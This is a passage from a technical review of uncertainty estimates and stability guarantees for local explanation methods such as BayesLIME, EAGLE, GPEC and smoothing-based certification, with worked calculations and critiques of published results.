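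The zero prior is unlikely to have caused both the better fit and the lower consistency. It amounts to a ridge penalty, which can't improve a linear surrogate's fit to the samples used for fitting. It can improve the fit to fresh samples by reducing the effect of noise, but that should also make repeated runs agree more closely. A difference in how the two methods were implemented or scored seems more likely. The result is a reason to rerun the comparison with identical samples, but it isn't evidence that Bayesian regression makes LIME less consistent.

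Zhao and colleagues did not measure input stability in any of their experiments, since they kept the input the same and changed only the random masks or the kernel width. The closest evidence comes from Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, who also measured how similar the explanation of a data point is to those of its two nearest neighbours in the data set. BayLIME without a prior scored between 0.602 and 0.868, lower than LIME on seven of the eight data sets. But the test used no informative prior, and neighbouring rows in a table can differ far more than an image and an imperceptibly altered copy of it.

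The effect of an informative prior on input stability would depend on the prior's source. A prior from a fixed set of similar images would stay the same when the image changed slightly, so it would reduce changes in the explanation by construction. It would do so even if the predicted class changed, which could produce a stuck explanation. A Grad-CAM prior would change with the image, so any sudden shift in the heatmap would partly carry over to the BayLIME explanation. Reusing the original image's heatmap for the altered image would prevent this, but the explanation would then rest partly on an image other than the one being classified.

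## How can a local explanation state its own uncertainty?

A LIME attribution of 0.10 looks the same whether LIME queried the classifier 100 times or 10,000. A user could estimate the noise by rerunning LIME many times, but BayesLIME, which Slack and colleagues introduced, estimates it from a single run. BayesSHAP does the same for KernelSHAP. Both give each attribution a credible interval, a range that contains the attribution with a stated probability if the Bayesian model is right.

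### The model behind BayesLIME

BayesLIME puts a probability model around LIME's regression. It assumes that the classifier's output for mask zᵢ is

yᵢ = zᵢᵀβ + εᵢ, with εᵢ ~ N(0, σ²/wᵢ)

The error εᵢ is the part of the output that the linear formula misses. Dividing its variance by the weight wᵢ allows larger errors on images far from the original. The prior for the attributions is a bell curve around zero,

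β ~ N(0, σ²I)

and σ² has a prior of its own, a scaled inverse chi-squared distribution. Setting that prior's two parameters close to zero leaves σ² almost entirely to the samples. BayLIME, by contrast, can bring in outside information through a prior mean other than zero.

After N queries, the attributions have the posterior mean β̂ and, for a given σ², the covariance σ²V, where

V = (Σᵢ wᵢzᵢzᵢᵀ + I)⁻¹ and β̂ = V Σᵢ wᵢyᵢzᵢ

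BayesLIME computes β̂ with LIME's ridge regression, using a penalty of 1. Given the same samples, the two methods therefore return the same attributions, and BayesLIME adds only an estimate of their uncertainty.

The estimate of σ² comes from how far the surrogate misses the classifier's outputs:

s² = [Σᵢ wᵢ(yᵢ − zᵢᵀβ̂)² + ‖β̂‖²] / N

The term ‖β̂‖² comes from the prior and matters less as N grows. Because σ² is itself uncertain, the posterior for each attribution is a Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails than a bell curve. Its centre is β̂ⱼ and its scale is √(s²Vⱼⱼ). The error also has a t-distribution, with centre zero and scale s for a sample of weight 1. With a few hundred samples, the t-distribution is almost a bell curve, so the 95% credible interval is about

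β̂ⱼ ± 1.96 √(s²Vⱼⱼ)

In the earlier example of run-to-run noise, s² was 0.02, the average weight π was 0.5, and two superpixels had attributions of 0.10 and 0.07. The variance formula given there makes Vⱼⱼ roughly 4/(πN) for LIME's coin-flip masks. After 200 queries, both intervals are ±0.055, so they run from 0.045 to 0.155 and from 0.015 to 0.125. They overlap heavily, but the posterior probability that the first superpixel's attribution is larger is still about 77%. This probability is more useful than the intervals to a user who cares about the ranking, because two intervals can overlap even when the order is nearly certain.

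### Sampling error and misfit

More queries narrow the intervals because Vⱼⱼ shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but s² settles at the error that the best linear formula leaves. The table continues the example, and its last column shows the range that contains about 95% of the surrogate's errors on samples of average weight.

| Samples | Interval for one attribution | Error of the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
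| 200 | ±0.055 | ±0.39 |
| 1,540 | ±0.020 | ±0.39 |
| 6,150 | ±0.010 | ±0.39 |
| 100,000 | ±0.0025 | ±0.39 |

A surrogate that describes the classifier badly can therefore still have a narrow interval. Even when the surrogate fits well, its attribution for a region may not match the effect of adding or removing that region. In the three-superpixel image from the first section, adding region a to an empty image raises the classifier's output by 0.50, and removing it from the full image lowers the output by 0.60. LIME's attribution for a was 0.55, halfway between the two. After 10,000 samples, the credible interval would run from about 0.549 to 0.551, which excludes both values.

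*Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (Chugh, Prasad and Shah, 2026) uses the standard terms for this distinction. More samples can reduce epistemic uncertainty, while aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible noise in the data. "Aleatoric" fits LIME poorly, because the surrogate's misfit is the same every time for the same mask, and a more flexible surrogate could remove it. In the three-superpixel example, adding a term for a and b together would reduce the misfit to zero. A survey by Knab and colleagues lists a method that models local nonlinearity as well as uncertainty, BMB-LIME by Hung and Lee.

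### How many more queries does a given interval need?

Because the variance of an attribution is about 4s²/(πN), a user can run a small first batch, measure s² and π, and work out how many more queries a chosen precision requires. Slack and colleagues give the formula

G = 4s² / [π(W/q)²] − S

where S is the number of queries already made, G is the number still needed, W is the target width of the interval (a single number, unlike LIME's matrix of weights) and q is 1.96 for 95% intervals.

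With s² = 0.02, π = 0.5, S = 200 and W = 0.02, the first term is 0.08 / [0.5 × (0.02/1.96)²], or about 1,537, so the user needs about 1,340 more queries. For W = 0.01, the first term is about 6,147 and the user needs about 5,950 more.

Slack and colleagues call W the width of the credible interval, but in the printed formula it is half the width. After 1,537 queries, the variance is 0.08/(0.5 × 1,537) = 0.000104 and the standard deviation is 0.0102, so the interval is ±0.02, or 0.04 wide. To get an interval 0.02 wide, a user has to set W to 0.01 and run 5,950 more queries instead of 1,340.

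The formula also underestimates the number of queries needed when the first batch is small compared with the number of superpixels. A regression with 60 superpixels and an intercept has 61 coefficients, so it fits some of the noise in its 200 samples and its residuals are too small. Since s² divides by N rather than N − 61, it understates the error variance by about 30%. If s² is 0.02, the true variance is probably nearer 0.029, which raises the total from about 1,540 queries to 2,210. Recalculating G after every batch would correct most of this. For the same reason, the 95% intervals after 200 samples would contain the limiting value only about 90% of the time.

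The factor of 4 depends on LIME's masks keeping or hiding each superpixel with equal probability, so it may not apply to BayesSHAP. If the software draws masks in proportion to the Shapley weights, the same derivation gives a factor of about 9 for 60 superpixels.

### Which masks focused sampling prefers

BayesLIME can also use its uncertainty to choose the masks, which Slack and colleagues call focused sampling. It works as follows:

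1. Query the classifier on a few random masks and fit the surrogate.
2. Generate a large pool of random candidate masks without querying any of them.
3. Calculate how uncertain the surrogate is about the output for each candidate.
4. Choose a batch, favouring the candidates with the most uncertainty, and query the classifier on it.
5. Refit the surrogate and repeat until the budget runs out.

In their tests, Chugh and colleagues started with 10 masks and added 10 at a time from pools of 1,000, up to 500 queries.

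The uncertainty in step 3 is the predictive variance,

var(z) = (1 + zᵀVz) s² × ν/(ν − 2)

where ν is approximately N. All candidates in a round share the same s² and ν, so only zᵀVz affects the choice. V contains the earlier masks and their weights but none of the classifier's outputs. Focused sampling therefore can't send extra queries to places where the classifier behaves unexpectedly. Given the random pools, a user could work out the whole sequence of masks before querying the classifier at all.

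When masks are drawn by coin flips and have similar weights, and the surrogate has an intercept, zᵀVz averages about (d + 1)/(πN) for every mask, where d is the number of superpixels. Without an intercept, it averages about 4k(1 − k/(d + 1))/(πN) for a mask with k visible superpixels, which is highest when half are visible. Random masks already show about half the superpixels, so in either case the candidates differ little, and those differences come from chance in the earlier draws. If the first few masks always happened to hide an ear and the grass behind it together, the regression couldn't separate their effects. A mask that hides only one of them would then have a high variance, so focused sampling would favor it.

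Balancing the masks helps most when there are few samples. The variance of a coefficient is roughly 4s²/(π(N − d)) with random masks and would be 4s²/(πN) with perfectly balanced ones. Random masks therefore need about d more queries to reach the same variance. For an image with 60 superpixels, that is about 60 queries, which matters much more in a total of 100 than in a total of 1,000.

Slack and colleagues report a much larger reduction in queries. In their image experiment, explanations with focused sampling settled within a few hundred queries, while those with random sampling took more than 1,000. Better balance alone can't explain this if the weights are similar, but very uneven weights might, because random sampling then wastes many more queries. Focused sampling may also settle on a different answer, since it changes the mix of images on which LIME fits the surrogate. In the three-superpixel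 example, region a's coefficient is 0.5 plus 0.1 times the share of samples in which b is visible, as long as a and b vary independently. The coefficient is 0.55 if the masks show b half the time and 0.575 if they show it three quarters of the time, so an explanation that settles quickly could be settling on the second value.

### Accounting for closeness

Chugh and colleagues argue that the rule itself is flawed because the predictive variance leaves out the candidate's own weight. With a narrow kernel, the surrogate has little information about heavily masked images, so their variances are high and focused sampling picks them. But LIME gives those samples almost no weight in the regression.

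Their method, EAGLE (Expected Active Gain for Local Explanations), asks instead how much a candidate would reduce the uncertainty about the attributions. A new sample adds wzzᵀ to the inverse of V, so the expected gain in information is

½ log(1 + w zᵀVz)

and the best candidate is the one with the largest w zᵀVz. Suppose one candidate hides a quarter of the image and has a weight of 0.87 and a zᵀVz of 0.30, while another hides three quarters and has a weight of 0.14 and a zᵀVz of 0.40. Focused sampling favours the heavily masked one. EAGLE picks the other, whose expected gain is about four times as large.

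On six data sets, EAGLE needed 310 to 390 queries to shrink the posterior as much as BayesLIME did with 500. EAGLE's rule maximises almost exactly this shrinkage, so the comparison favours EAGLE by design. EAGLE also sets the ridge penalty to the number of superpixels. With 50 superpixels, 500 samples and an average weight of 0.5, a penalty of 50 would reduce each attribution by nearly half. The order of the superpixels could stay the same, but a credible interval around the reduced value would usually exclude the value that LIME converges to.

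### What the intervals cover

To test their credible intervals, Slack and colleagues treated each method's own attributions from 10,000 samples as the true values. Depending on the data set, BayesLIME's 95% intervals contained these values 91.4% to 97.2% of the time, and BayesSHAP's did so 87.9% to 98.4% of the time. BayesSHAP's intervals were therefore noticeably too narrow on at least one data set, where they missed about 12% of the time instead of 5%. Overall, though, the intervals give a fair idea of how much an attribution would change if the user ran many more queries.

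The coverage test can't show whether the attribution describes the classifier correctly, because its reference has the same systematic errors as the explanation. In the earlier example with four bright pixels, the attribution was 0.32 with black fill, −0.08 with white and 0 with the mean colour. BayesLIME could produce a narrow interval around each of these values, and all three intervals would pass the test even though no two overlapped.

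Coverage is also an average over many attributions, so it can be about 95% even if the intervals are too wide for some superpixels and too narrow for others. This could happen because, under the model, errors on samples of equal weight have the same variance, whereas a real classifier may be nearly linear for some combinations of regions and erratic for others.

### Where the extra stability comes from

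Slack and colleagues also report that their methods were 53% more stable on average when the input changed slightly. They measured stability with the local Lipschitz estimate from the second section, using 40 test points per data set.

This improvement must come from the choice of masks or their number, not from the Bayesian regression. The regression's posterior mean is the ridge estimate that LIME already computes, so both methods would get the same stability score on the same samples. In seminar slides, Slack (2022) likewise listed better stability as a benefit of focused sampling.

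Because run-to-run noise inflates the Lipschitz estimate, focused sampling could have lowered the score just by reducing that noise. With 60 superpixels and 100 samples, perfectly balanced masks would cut the standard deviation of a coefficient by about 38%, which is a large part of the 53% improvement. With a dozen columns of tabular data, the possible gain would be much smaller. To see how much of the improvement remains without the noise, one could run LIME's ordinary regression on the masks that focused sampling selected, using the same masks for the original input and its altered copy.

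Chugh and colleagues later compared the methods with 500 queries each and found a smaller benefit. They measured consistency as the overlap between the top-five feature lists from repeated runs (shared features divided by all features on either list), averaged over 50 inputs per data set.

| Method | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.733 | 0.704 |
| BayLIME | 0.720 | 0.739 |
| BayesLIME | 0.765 | 0.755 |
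| GLIME | 0.519 | 0.920 |
| EAGLE | 0.861 | 0.825 |

On ImageNet, BayesLIME's 0.755 corresponds to about 4.3 shared superpixels out of five, compared with 4.1 for LIME. On the four tabular data sets, BayesLIME was slightly less consistent than LIME on three and slightly more consistent on the fourth. We would expect this from the argument about balanced masks, since little is left to gain by 500 queries. The comparison doesn't directly contradict the 53%, because Chugh and colleagues reran the methods on unchanged inputs.

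Slack and colleagues also ran a study in which 31 people tried to recognise handwritten digits after the researchers had hidden the parts that an explanation marked as most important. The participants got 30.7% wrong when BayesLIME had chosen the parts and 25.7% wrong when LIME had, so the parts BayesLIME chose were somewhat more important to people. A classifier may read digits differently, so this is evidence that BayesLIME agrees with human vision, not that it is faithful to the classifier. The participants also didn't use credible intervals, so the study didn't test whether intervals help people decide when to trust an explanation, which is the more relevant question for BayesLIME.

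### Agreement between rankings

Schulz and colleagues measure uncertainty in the superpixels' ranks instead of their attributions. Their method fits many LIME surrogates to bootstrapped sets of masks. Bootstrapping draws a new set from an existing one at random, with repeats, so the method can fit hundreds of surrogates without querying the classifier again. Each surrogate ranks the superpixels, and the user sees every superpixel's mean rank and its ordinal consensus, which measures how closely the surrogates agree on that rank.

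To calculate ordinal consensus for one superpixel among m, let Fᵢ be the share of surrogates that give it rank i or better. Then

C = 1 − 2 Σ min(Fᵢ, 1 − Fᵢ) / (m − 1)

with the sum running from i = 1 to m − 1. With eight superpixels, C is 0.97 for one that 90% of surrogates rank first and 10% rank second. It is 0.43 if all eight ranks are equally common, and 0 if half the surrogates rank the superpixel first and half rank it last. A credible interval wouldn't reveal that last pattern, because BayesLIME's posterior always has a single peak.

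Unlike BayesLIME, the bootstrap doesn't assume that all errors have the same variance, but it needs many samples. A bootstrapped set of 100 masks contains only about 63 different ones, which is barely enough for 60 superpixels, though it was ample for the eight that Schulz and colleagues used. Ordinal consensus also shares a drawback with rank correlation, since it gives a low score to unimportant superpixels that keep swapping places.

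### Gaussian-process surrogates

A Gaussian process predicts the output at a new point from the outputs at nearby points, with an uncertainty that grows as those points get farther away or less alike. Unlike a linear surrogate, it can follow curves. Saini and Prasad (2021), in *Select Wisely and Explain*, used one in UnRAvEL, which chooses each query x to maximise

−‖x − x₀ − σ̄ε / log n‖ + σₙ(x)

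Here x₀ is the original input, σₙ(x) is the surrogate's uncertainty at x, σ̄ is the average standard deviation of the features, ε is a random number and n counts the queries. The first term keeps the queries close to the original, and the second favours points where the surrogate is uncertain. The random shift shrinks slowly and is still typically about a fifth of σ̄ after 100 queries.

Saini and Prasad say that UnRAvEL's queries eventually coincide with the original input, and they take this as a sign that the method can detect when to stop. But copies of the original can't show which features matter, so a method whose later queries are copies may be consistent for the wrong reason. The surrogate's uncertainty is also about the classifier's output at a given point. UnRAvEL derives its feature scores from the fitted surrogate in a separate step and doesn't attach an interval to each.

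With 100 queries per explanation, UnRAvEL was far more consistent than LIME on three tabular classification tasks. The average distance between two top-five lists (1 minus their overlap) was 0.15 to 0.30 for UnRAvEL and 0.52 to 0.83 for LIME. On two regression tasks, the distances were 0.54 and 0.70 for UnRAvEL's standard version and 0.66 and 0.69 for LIME. For images, Saini and Prasad compared the maps only visually, and UnRAvEL's maps with 100 samples resembled LIME's with 10,000.

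Chugh and colleagues, who include Prasad, got very different results. On the Adult income data, they found an overlap of 0.276 between UnRAvEL's lists, while Saini and Prasad's figures imply 0.71. The two papers used different classifiers and numbers of queries, which may explain part of the gap. UnRAvEL's overlap was 0.148 on MNIST and 0.099 on ImageNet. Two random lists of five would score about 0.15 with the 20 superpixels used for MNIST and 0.06 with the 50 used for ImageNet, so UnRAvEL's lists on MNIST were no more consistent than chance.

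*Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi et al., 2022) applies a Gaussian process to the explanations themselves. Its method, GPEC, measures how well the explanations of many inputs predict the explanation of a new one. Two inputs count as similar only if the decision boundary near them, where the classifier is undecided between classes, is simple. GPEC measures the boundary's complexity by the distance between points along it. This distance is shortest when the boundary is straight, and every bend increases it.

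For one attribution, GPEC's uncertainty at the new input x* is

k(x*, x*) − kᵀ(K + D)⁻¹k

where k lists the similarities between x* and the inputs already explained, K holds the similarities among those inputs, and D is a diagonal matrix with the sampling variance of each explanation. BayesLIME can supply these variances. With a single explained input and a scale on which identical inputs have a similarity of 1, the formula becomes 1 − k²/(1 + v), where v is the sampling variance. If k is 0.9 and v is 0.1, the uncertainty is 0.26, and unlimited queries would lower it to 0.19. If a twisting boundary reduces k to 0.3, the uncertainty is 0.92 and unlimited queries would lower it only to 0.91.

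Unlike BayesLIME's intervals, GPEC's uncertainty estimate covers the danger that a precise explanation may be a poor guide to nearly identical inputs. In plots of classifiers with two features, Hill and colleagues found that GPEC's uncertainty rose near complicated parts of the decision boundary, while BayesLIME's and BayesSHAP's stayed fairly uniform. They then simplified classifiers through regularisation, which penalises complexity during training, and checked whether the average uncertainty fell. The table shows the fall from no penalty to the strongest one, calculated from their averages. The neural network results are for regularisation that penalises large weights.

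| Data set | Fall in GPEC's uncertainty | Fall in BayesLIME's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Census | 26% | 2% |
| Online shoppers | 56% | 5% |
| German credit | 91% | 47% |
| MNIST | 67% | 70% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83% | 74% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3% | Not tested |

Hill and colleagues describe BayesLIME's estimates as relatively flat on tabular data, which is true for two of the three datasets. On the two simple image datasets, BayesLIME responded about as strongly as GPEC. This is plausible because a smoother classifier is closer to linear, which lowers s² and narrows BayesLIME's intervals. GPEC's advantage on images is therefore unproven. Its uncertainty hardly changed on CIFAR-10, the only dataset of colour photographs. GPEC also depends on finding points on the decision boundary and estimating distances along it, which Hill and colleagues describe as unsolved research problems.

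### Calibration and uncertain classifiers

Conformal prediction, which doesn't need a Bayesian model, measures a method's errors on a separate set of calibration examples and sets its margins so that a chosen share of new cases falls inside them. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) applies this idea to explanations for image classifiers. The standard guarantee requires new images to resemble the calibration images, but it doesn't require Gaussian errors or a linear classifier. It holds only on average over images, so a user can't be sure that a particular explanation is good.

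BayesLIME's intervals take the classifier's output as given. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that LIME explains a single predicted number and ignores the classifier's uncertainty about it, so a confident-looking explanation can accompany an uncertain prediction. A credible interval doesn't help, because a classifier that gives "lion" and "cheetah" similar probabilities can still respond to masks perfectly linearly and produce very narrow intervals.

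An explanation method can include the classifier's uncertainty by explaining several plausible versions of the classifier. Schulz and colleagues trained five networks on the same data and took each output from one chosen at random. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) needs only one trained network. A Laplace approximation represents uncertainty about the network's weights as a bell curve around their trained values, and the method can draw alternative networks from that curve. On 300 electrical signals, the average of the resulting explanations had better deletion and insertion scores than LIME or KernelSHAP. However, the method ran the classifier 7,400 times per explanation, while LIME and KernelSHAP had 128 samples each, so the extra computation may account for some of the lead.

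## When is the classifier itself the cause of an unstable explanation?

If a classifier's output bends sharply near an image, a correct explanation may have to change sharply there too. Suppose the probability of "lion" depends on the brightness x of one region, on a scale from 0 to 1:

f(x) = 0.9 − |x − 0.5|

The probability peaks at a brightness of 0.5 and falls off evenly on both sides. At x = 0.499 the slope is +1, so brightening the region raises the probability. At x = 0.501 the slope is −1, so brightening lowers it. Both gradients are correct, and the output is 0.899 at both points. The gradient changes from +1 to −1 over a brightness change of 0.002, which gives a Lipschitz ratio of 2/0.002 = 1,000.

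Occlusion is stable here because, with black (0) as the fill, its attribution is f(x) − f(0) = 0.899 − 0.4 = 0.499 at both points. Curvature in the output makes the gradient change quickly, but occlusion's attribution changes quickly only where the output is steep. If the peak were rounded so that the slope fell evenly from +1 to −1 over a brightness range of 0.1, the gradient would change by only 20 per unit of brightness.

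### How much averaging over noise guarantees

SmoothGrad blends the two slopes by averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, give a limit on how fast the result can change. If the gradient's length never exceeds G and the noise has standard deviation σ, their theorem puts SmoothGrad's Lipschitz constant at no more than

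G / (2σ)

The theorem also covers C-LIME, a continuous form of LIME that adds Gaussian noise to the input values instead of hiding superpixels. C-LIME gives all samples the same weight and uses no regularization penalty. With unlimited samples, its coefficients equal the average gradient over the noisy copies, so it gives the same explanation as SmoothGrad. The theorem doesn't cover the usual image version of LIME.

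With G = 1 and σ = 0.1, the stated limit is 5, so a change of length 0.01 in the image can move the explanation by at most 0.05. Doubling σ to 0.2 halves these figures to 2.5 and 0.025. The limit doesn't depend on the number of pixels.

The constant seems too small, though. For the peak above, the average slope changes fastest at the top, at a rate of about 0.80/σ, which is 8 for σ = 0.1 and exceeds the stated limit of 5. The proof relies on Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much the distributions of noisy copies of two nearby images can differ. When gradients can point in opposite directions, that argument gives a limit of G/σ, or 10 in this case. Doubling the noise still halves the corrected limit.

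The theorem also assumes unlimited samples. In their experiments, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues found that with less noise, both methods converged faster and gave robust explanations from fewer samples. More noise makes the explanation from unlimited samples steadier but can make one from a small sample less steady, so a user with a fixed number of samples can't rely on adding noise to make explanations steadier.

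They also calculate how many samples are enough to come close to the ideal explanation. All else equal, going from 60 features to the 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph roughly doubles that number for SmoothGrad but multiplies it by about 5,000 for C-LIME. In practice, both methods needed far fewer samples than calculated.

### Methods that hide features

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, derive a limit for methods that hide parts of the input. The limit depends on the classifier's Lipschitz constant L, the largest change in its output per unit of change in the image. If the image changes by a distance Δ while the regions and the fill colour stay the same, hiding the same regions in both versions can't increase the distance between them. The output for any given mask therefore changes by at most LΔ.

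An occlusion score or Shapley value is an average of differences between two outputs, so it changes by at most 2LΔ. If all d regions change by that much, the list of attributions moves by

2√d · LΔ

This is therefore the limit for the whole explanation. RISE averages single outputs, so its limit is half as large. For 60 superpixels, the explanation can move by at most 15.5LΔ with occlusion or Shapley values and 7.7LΔ with RISE.

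LIME's limit depends on its settings. With a very wide kernel, its coefficient is the Banzhaf value, a difference between two means, and has the same limit as occlusion. Lin and colleagues also compare the methods by how much they amplify the combined change in the outputs for all masks. On this measure, the Banzhaf value is the most robust and occlusion is the least. Occlusion uses only d + 1 outputs, so an isolated change in one of them affects the result much more than it would affect an average over all 2ᵈ masks.

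The limit no longer applies if the software recomputes the superpixels, because the attributions then describe different regions. The limit still holds with LIME's mean-colour fill, because averaging pixels can't enlarge a change. Realistic filling can make an explanation more sensitive to small changes in the image, because the fill depends on the visible part. If the method averages over all plausible contents of the hidden part, the limit uses L + 2BM in place of L, where B is the largest possible output (1 for a probability) and M measures how quickly the plausible contents change with the visible part. For a probability with L = 1 and M = 0.5, the limit doubles.

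These limits are loose, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. L comes from the steepest point in the input space, which may be far from any real image, and it is hard to calculate for a deep network. The theory is more useful as a guide to training. A network's L can't exceed the product of its layers' norms, which measure how much each layer can amplify a change in its input. Reducing each norm by 10% in a ten-layer network would reduce this product by 65%.

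Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, reduces these norms. Lin and colleagues found that stronger weight decay made Shapley explanations change less under the same disturbances, on both tabular wine data and MNIST digits. Part of the improvement may come from the attributions being smaller, which also makes the differences between them smaller. Lin and colleagues also cite research showing that a classifier can be built so that LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations of which features it relies on.

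### Classifiers that are smooth most of the time

A single steep spot can make L enormous even if the classifier is smooth almost everywhere else. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, therefore allow exceptions. A classifier is probabilistically Lipschitz if

P(‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖) ≥ 1 − α

for random pairs of inputs no more than r apart. The matching property of an explanation method is its astuteness, the probability that the explanations of such a pair differ by at most λ‖x − x′‖.

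For SHAP, astuteness is provably at least 1 − β when λ = 2√d · L. Suppose 95% of nearby pairs satisfy the condition with L = 2, and there are 60 features. Then λ is about 31, so for at least 95% of nearby pairs, the explanations differ by at most 31 times the distance between the inputs. If two inputs in such a pair are 0.01 apart, their explanations differ by at most 0.31.

The factor 2√d is the same as in Lin and colleagues' limit, but a few places where the classifier is steep no longer make the guarantee useless. The difficulty is that β is at least as large as α and may be much larger, because SHAP queries the classifier on inputs with hidden features, where it may be less smooth than on real inputs. Khan and colleagues show that β approaches α under a condition on how rarely features are exactly zero in the data, but this doesn't establish how the network treats a photograph with half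 its regions blacked out.

The result also guarantees only a minimum level of astuteness based on the classifier's smoothness, so a low minimum doesn't prove that the explanations are unstable.

### Training schemes that help both

Huang and colleagues tested whether making a classifier's predictions more robust also makes its explanations more robust. Their theory concerns gradient explanations. Let ℓ be the network's loss, which measures how wrong its prediction is, and suppose the gradient of ℓ changes by at most K per unit of distance. Within a distance r of the image, the gradient then changes by at most Kr, and the loss by at most

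‖∇ℓ‖r + Kr²/2

For example, take a gradient of length 2, K = 40 and r = 0.1. The loss can change by up to 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, and the gradient can change by up to 4, enough to reverse it. Halving either the gradient or K lowers the limit on the loss change to 0.3, but only halving K lowers the limit on the gradient change, from 4 to 2. Reducing curvature should therefore help both the prediction and the explanation.

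They trained networks in five ways: ordinary training, a penalty on the gradient, a penalty on the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature), both penalties together, and adversarial training. Adversarial training repeatedly finds small image changes that make the network perform badly and trains it on the altered images. The table leaves out the combined penalties, whose results were close to those of the Hessian penalty alone. The table's probabilities are for small random changes to the image, and "lowest correlation" is the worst result the genetic search found without changing the predicted class.

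| Data set | Training | Probability of misclassification | Lowest correlation | Probability of shifted explanation | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.06 | 2% | 99.1% |
| MNIST | Gradient penalty | 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.10 | 10⁻⁷ | 98.9% |
| MNIST | Hessian penalty | 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.17 | 10⁻⁹ | 98.9% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 10⁻³⁷ | 0.21 | 10⁻¹² | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.02 | 10⁻⁸ | 87.8% |
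| CIFAR-10 | Gradient penalty | 10⁻¹² | 0.01 | 10⁻⁹ | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Hessian penalty | 10⁻³³ | 0.08 | 10⁻⁴³ | 77.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 0.25 | below 10⁻⁴³ | 70.3% |
| CelebA | Ordinary | 10⁻⁶ | 0.08 | 10⁻⁹ | 91.7% |
| CelebA | Gradient penalty | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.06 | 10⁻³⁰ | 91.2% |
| CelebA | Hessian penalty | 10⁻³³ | 0.09 | below 10⁻⁴³ | 90.4% |
| CelebA | Adversarial | 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.55 | below 10⁻⁴³ | 78.9% |

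The Hessian penalty and adversarial training improved both kinds of robustness on every data set. Across the five training schemes, the rank correlation between the two probabilities is 1.0 on MNIST and about 0.9 on each of the other data sets. This supports Huang and colleagues' claim of a strong link, but they tested only five networks per data set and don't say which explanation method produced these figures.

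The worst case improved much less than the probability. The average worst case stayed above 0.40, the cut-off for a shifted explanation, only for the adversarially trained CelebA network. For the other networks, a search can still usually find a change that shifts the explanation.

Adversarial training did little to prevent stuck explanations once the prediction had changed, except on MNIST. The highest correlation between the old and new maps fell from 0.93 to 0.59 on MNIST, but only from 0.85 to 0.80 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.86 to 0.81 on CelebA. Stuck explanations did become rarer, as expected when fewer predictions change.

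Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 17.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 12.8 on CelebA. The Hessian penalty seems the better trade-off on CelebA, where it lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points, but on CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy by almost 10.

Huang and colleagues attribute unstable explanations to the geometry of the network rather than to the explanation method, but their own results don't support this. Different methods had very different failure rates on the same ImageNet network, and LIME's failure rate on digits depended mostly on whether it recomputed the superpixels.

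### Guaranteeing that a prediction holds

Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, use "stability" in another sense. Their explanations select some of the features. An explanation is stable if the classifier makes the same prediction from the selected features alone and with any number of the others added back. In one of their examples, a network recognised a goldfish from the top quarter of the image, but adding a single patch changed its prediction to "axolotl".

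In Xue and colleagues' test, the image and the selection stay fixed and only the prediction can change, unlike in tests of input stability. An explanation can pass one test and fail the other. Selecting the whole image is always stable by their definition because there is nothing left to add, so it also matters that the selection is small.

Checking every possible addition is impractical. If an explanation selects 16 of 64 patches, there are 2⁴⁸ (about 280 trillion) ways to add patches from the other 48. Xue and colleagues instead change the classifier through multiplicative smoothing, which keeps each feature with probability λ, hides the rest, and averages the classifier's outputs over the resulting copies of the image.

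A newly added patch is visible in only a share λ of the copies, so it can change the average probability of any class by at most λ. Adding r patches can lower the leading class by rλ and raise the runner-up by rλ. The prediction therefore holds for up to

r = (p₁ − p₂) / (2λ)

added patches, where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest class probabilities when the smoothed classifier sees only the selected patches. The same formula, with the probabilities for the full image, gives the number of unselected patches that one can remove from it.

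The next table applies the formula to an image of 64 patches, of which the explanation selects 16. The last column assumes probabilities of 0.70 for "goldfish" and 0.10 for "axolotl".

| λ | Selected patches visible per copy, on average | Largest possible guarantee | Guarantee for 0.70 and 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 8 | 1 patch | None |
| 1/4 | 4 | 2 patches | 1 patch |
| 1/8 | 2 | 4 patches | 2 patches |

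The largest guarantee at λ = 1/8 covers only 4 of the 64 patches, or about 6% of the image, and it requires the classifier to be certain of its answer from about two patches at a time. Xue and colleagues could guarantee more for removals from the full image because each copy then shows about eight patches.

One experiment used a vision transformer with SHAP explanations, certifying 2,000 ImageNet photographs and attacking another sample of 250. The attacks often had to alter up to half of the image before the prediction changed. The real limits may therefore be much larger than the guaranteed ones, though a stronger attack might have succeeded by altering less of the image.

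One smoothed prediction requires 64 runs of the original classifier. Xue and colleagues choose the masks so that these 64 runs give the exact average, which would take 2⁶⁴ runs with independent masks. A LIME explanation of the smoothed classifier with 1,000 samples would still take 64,000 runs. Smoothing also lowers accuracy, more for ResNet50 than for the transformer. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier.

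A probabilistic guarantee is weaker but can apply to the original classifier. It comes from adding randomly chosen patches to the selection many times and counting how often the prediction stays the same. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on sampling error, 738 trials are enough to estimate this rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. The number of trials needed doesn't depend on image size or on how many patches are added. But if only one of the 48 unselected patches changes the prediction from goldfish to axolotl, adding one patch at random preserves the prediction 98% of the time, so a high rate doesn't rule out such a patch.

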